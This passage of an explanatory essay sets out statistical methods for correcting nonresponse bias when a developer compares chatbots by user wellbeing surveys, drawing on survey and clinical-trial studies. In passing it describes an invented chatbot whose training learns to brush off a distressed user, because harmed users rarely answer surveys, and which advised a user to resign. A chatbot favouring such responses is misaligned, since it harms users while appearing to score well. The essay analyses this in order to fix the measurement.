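The silent users of the invented model A average 6.08, and those of B average 5.26. Weighting the silent users and the respondents by their shares of all users gives the true means, 0.48 × 6.33 + 0.52 × 6.08 = 6.20 for A and 0.38 × 6.68 + 0.62 × 5.26 = 5.80 for B. To estimate the silent users' averages, the developer needs only a random sample of them and an answer from everyone in it. This doesn't require a theory of why people went silent, a shadow variable or records that identify harmed users.

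The price is some extra chance error, because each traced person stands for $k=n_2/m$ silent ones:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)\approx\frac{S^2}{n}+\frac{n_2}{n}\cdot\frac{k-1}{n}\,S_2^2$$

$S^2$ is the variance of all users' scores, and $S_2^2$ is the variance among users who did not answer. If the developer traces 100 people per model, $k$ is 5.2 for A and 6.2 for B. A's lead of 0.40 then has a standard error of about 0.16, so the chance of ranking the models wrongly is below 1%. Tracing 50 people per model would give a standard error of 0.22, and tracing 200 would give 0.12.

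Statistical agencies save money by following up only a subsample of the people who haven't responded. NORC, an American survey organisation, describes how the Census Bureau contacted households for its American Community Survey by post, then by telephone, and then followed up a subsample of those that still hadn't responded. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to part of the sample.

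A developer would have to watch for differences in how and when it collects the scores. A user who skipped the online form in May may give an interviewer a higher score in July because she answers more cheerfully in conversation, or because she has recovered since May. Also calling some of the people who answered in May would show how much these differences change the scores.

Tracing could also supply scores for training. The developer decides whom to trace, so it knows each silent user's exact chance of selection and can weight the answers accordingly. These weights remain correct when the chatbot changes. In the earlier example of the distressed user, training favoured brushing her off because brushed-off users rarely answered. With correctly weighted follow-up, training would favour helping her once about 20% of the traced users answered, provided that helped and brushed-off users were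 equally willing to answer. But if the developer traced one silent user in ten, each traced user's score would count ten times in the update, which would make training noisier.

### When the traced people stay silent too

Some people won't answer an interviewer either. Suppose tracing gets answers from 80% of the silent users who are well but only 40% of those who came to harm, under both models. If the developer treats the people it reached as typical of all silent users, the estimates are 6.41 for A and 6.19 for B. The two models are in the right order again, but the gap is 0.22 instead of 0.40.

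If B's harmed users are as unwilling to talk to the interviewer as they were to fill in the survey, and only 10% of those who skipped the survey answer, B's estimate is 6.66 and B stays ahead. With the other rates unchanged, B loses its lead only if more than about 24% of them answer. The developer can't check what share answered, because it doesn't know how many of the people it failed to reach were harmed.

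Survey statisticians use the term "hard core" for people who never answer. Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, suggests estimators for surveys with a hard core, but any such estimator has to assume something about them. The developer can at least put bounds on their scores, and those bounds are much narrower than before. If 40% of harmed users answer, the worst-case range for B shrinks from 6.2 points to about 2.3, before allowing for chance.

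### Paying a random group to answer

Another way to learn about silent users is to offer a randomly chosen group more for answering than the rest. Both groups then have the same true average score. If their respondents' averages differ by more than chance would produce, answering must be related to the score.

Suppose the developer offers money to a random half of B's users, and the offer raises the response rate from 50% to 55% among well users and from 10% to 20% among harmed ones. The respondent mean is 6.68 without the offer and 6.46 with it. The developer can also work out how the people who answered only because of the money are doing:

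$$\frac{E[OY\mid\text{offer}]-E[OY\mid\text{no offer}]}{P(O=1\mid\text{offer})-P(O=1\mid\text{no offer})}=\frac{2.875-2.54}{0.445-0.38}\approx5.15$$

This assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off answering or change what they say. If the developer guesses that everyone who still hasn't answered resembles these reluctant respondents, it gets 5.74 for B, close to the true 5.80. But if the money had attracted 70 more users per thousand, all of them well, the same guess would give 6.88, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected figure.

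*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a Norwegian survey about work during the first pandemic lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for taking part. In the online survey, 45.7% took part with no chance of a card, 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance, and 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance. Official records showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including the people who hadn't answered.

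Participants with the best chance of a card represented the population less accurately than those with no chance. Before the lockdown, they had earned 30% more than the population as a whole, compared with 18% more for those with no chance. Weighting by age, sex, immigration status and schooling often made the estimates less accurate. In the group with the best chance of a card, it raised the error in the share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

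The survey answers alone were enough to show a problem. In the unpaid group, 7.5% said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the best-paid group. This is useful to a chatbot developer, who has no official record of anyone's wellbeing to check the answers against.

Correcting the error was harder. Dutz and colleagues tried several established methods, and most gave ranges that were very wide or wrong. One common method assumes that earnings rise or fall steadily with people's reluctance to answer. It put average monthly earnings before the lockdown between $5,813 and $8,463, when the true figure was $3,096. It seems to have failed because payment and reminders brought in different kinds of people.

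| People who would answer | Share of those invited | Monthly earnings before lockdown | Employed before lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a late reminder, paid or not | 38% | $3,746 | 65% |
| Before the reminder, but only if paid | 5% | $6,766 | 92% |
| Only after the reminder, paid or not | 7% | $3,244 | 55% |
| Whole population | | $3,096 | 57% |

The earnings figure for people who needed payment is very uncertain, with a standard error of $1,900. Still, Dutz and colleagues argue that some people decline an invitation because the reward is too small, while others never see the invitation. Those who decline may be busy people with good jobs, and those who never see it may have weaker ties to work.

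The researchers built a model that includes both people who never saw an invitation and people who saw one but did not respond. It assumes, on the advice of Statistics Norway's survey staff, that 40% of people never saw an invitation, and that seeing one is unrelated to how much payment a person needs to take part. The resulting ranges contained the true value for five of six outcomes. When the researchers also assumed a straight-line relation between earnings and the payment needed, the range for earnings narrowed to between $4,171 and $4,376, which was still at least a third too high.

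Some chatbot users see the survey email and delete it, while others never see it because it goes to an address they no longer use. More money might persuade the first group, and a text message might reach the second. A developer that tried only one of these would learn about only one group, so it should randomise both the payments and the text messages.

### Counting the reminders

Even without random payments, a developer can record how many reminders each person needed before answering. In *Please Call Again* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and colleagues use such counts to compare two randomly assigned groups with different response rates. They rank people by reluctance to answer, assuming that someone who answered the eighth call is more reluctant than someone who answered the second. In the group with the higher response rate, they drop the people who needed the most calls until the same share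 of each group remains. The two groups should then be similar in reluctance.

They tried it on a French trial that randomly offered some unemployed people intensive counselling from private companies. About ten months later, a telephone survey reached 57% of a sample of 798, and the response rate was 13.7 percentage points higher among people offered the counselling. Unemployment records covered all 798, so the researchers could see what the survey would have got wrong.

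| Estimated effect on leaving unemployment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone, from the records | 9.6 |
| Survey respondents only | 13.6 |
| After dropping the most reluctant | 10.1 to 12.7 |
| Lee's trimming bounds | 0.3 to 21.7 |
| Worst-case bounds | −35.6 to 49.8 |

The correction moves the estimate in the right direction and gives a far narrower range than either kind of bound. The test is only suggestive, because the standard errors are 4 to 6 points. Behaghel and colleagues also point out that the effect among people who answer may differ from the effect among everyone, so an estimate close to 9.6 doesn't prove that the correction is right.

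When used to compare chatbots, the method shares the main limits of Lee's trimming. It leaves out most of B's harmed users, and it can't remove B's false lead when both models have 480 respondents. It also assumes that everyone can be placed in a single ranking by how reluctant they are to answer, and that the choice of model doesn't change that ranking. B does change it if it angers the people it harms, because they become the most reluctant to answer.

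*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses differences between early and late respondents to estimate the average for the whole population. This needs no extra data collection, but it assumes that the trend from early to late respondents continues among people who never answer. The Norwegian results give reason to doubt this assumption, because the trend there depended on whether a reminder or a payment had prompted people to respond.

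### What gets more people to answer

The evidence on how to keep people answering is weaker than the number of trials suggests. Cochrane's *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate* covers 81 experiments inside medical trials, with more than 100,000 participants. None of its 52 comparisons had high-certainty evidence. Moderate-certainty evidence supported three methods: kits for taking one's own medical samples, money combined with a reminder or advance notice, and a free pen at recruitment. Asking people to also keep a diary reduced retention.

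Money is the most relevant of these for a chatbot survey. Ostrovska (2023), in *Financial incentives (ID RET11)*, summarises the Cochrane result as a 7-percentage-point rise in retention, with a plausible range of 4 to 11 and low certainty. Money also works better than other rewards. A separate Cochrane review, described in *Designing and using incentives to support recruitment and retention in clinical trials*, found that it gave nearly twice the odds of a response (odds ratio 1.87). An earlier review, described in *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials*, found no clear benefit from gifts or donations to charity.

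*Response is increased using postal rather than electronic questionnaires* (Edwards and Perkins, 2024) pooled randomised trials and found that paper questionnaires sent by post got more responses. A chatbot company may not know where its users live, which would make this method hard to use.

Jabir and colleagues found that in trials of mental health chatbots, people assigned to the chatbot dropped out more often than those in the comparison group. Dropout was also higher when the chatbot came without human support. No characteristic of the participants reliably predicted who would leave, which makes it harder for a developer to correct the average by weighting on such characteristics.

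These reviews mostly count answers and don't show who answered because of the extra effort. In the earlier example, extra reminders reached only users who were well, which raised B's mean further. If a payment instead got 70 more of B's users to answer, all of whom had come to harm, the mean among B's respondents would fall from 6.68 to 6.11, below A's 6.33.

### Planning for users who leave

The developer has more options if it plans the survey before anyone uses the chatbot. No trial appears to have tested the following arrangements for this purpose, so the case for them rests on why people don't answer surveys.

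It could recruit a panel of people before they first use either model, ask how they are doing, and then assign them at random to A or B. A user who gives up on the model after two days stays on the panel. If everyone answered, a panel with about 240 people per model would compare A and B as precisely as surveying 1,000 users of each and tracing 100. Even if 5% of the people assigned to B stopped answering, about the rate in the trial of twenty-minute advice conversations, and all of them had come to harm, B's mean would be only 0.15 too high.

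But panel members are volunteers, and people who sign up for a study may be more careful with a chatbot's advice than Karin was. The developer also has to hide panel membership from the chatbot, or training could teach it to treat the panel better than other users. A few hundred people can help the developer choose between two finished models, but they can't supply scores for the huge number of conversations that training uses.

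The survey operator should have several ways to reach each person without relying on the product account. A user who closes her account may want the company to delete everything it holds about her, including her email address. The panel therefore needs its own consent agreement, which stays in force if she closes the account and can be cancelled separately.

An independent operator, such as a university or a statistics office, could help get answers from people who hold a grudge against the developer. Karin might tell a university researcher what she wouldn't tell the company whose chatbot encouraged her to resign. The operator could also share only the average for each model, so that the developer couldn't train on individual answers. Independence doesn't guarantee a high response rate, though. Statistics Norway had up-to-date contact details for nearly the whole population and sent six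 reminders, but more than half of the people it invited online still didn't take part.

Asking a single question when someone closes an account or cancels a subscription would reach some people before they leave. If half of B's 270 silent harmed users closed their accounts and half of those answered, the developer would hear from about 68 of them, more than twice the 30 who answered its survey. The question would miss anyone who simply stops opening the app. It would also record how people felt when they left, which may not be how they feel six weeks later. It has to be easy to skip, because making it harder to leave would add to users' unhappiness.

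Some records include people who don't answer surveys, as the Norwegian and French studies show. With users' permission, a researcher could check such records to see whether people who asked about resigning were in work six months later. Karin's lost salary would appear there even if she ignored every message. But her loneliness or her quarrel with her sister wouldn't, and many countries have no central register that researchers can use. Asking permission can also bring back the original problem, since people who distrust the company may refuse. Asking before they use the chatbot at least prevents its behaviour from affecting who agrees.

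### Pressure, cost and the people nobody reaches

All of these methods involve making requests of people who may want nothing more to do with the product. In *Use of strategies to improve retention in primary care randomised trials*, staff who ran medical trials thought £5 to £20 was a reasonable thank-you for a questionnaire, but saw more than £50 as coercion or bribery. Someone who resigned on a chatbot's advice and is now short of money would find a large payment especially hard to refuse. The operator should limit how often it contacts anyone and accept a refusal the first time. It can still record the refusal, which shows that the person saw the request.

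The cost of tracing matters less when comparing finished models than when training one. If tracing a person cost $50, following up 100 silent users of each of two models would cost $10,000, a small sum for a company deciding which chatbot to release. If 62% of a chatbot's million users didn't answer, as under B, tracing a tenth of those who didn't would cost around $3 million for each survey. Tracing also delays a score that already arrives late.

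Tracing may fail to reach the people a chatbot harmed most, including those who are in hospital, have lost their home or have died. If 60 of B's 300 harmed users can't be reached by any method and everyone else answers, B's measured mean is 5.98 instead of 5.80, an error nearly half the size of A's lead. The developer could find some of these people in a death register, but couldn't learn from it whether the chatbot had played a part.
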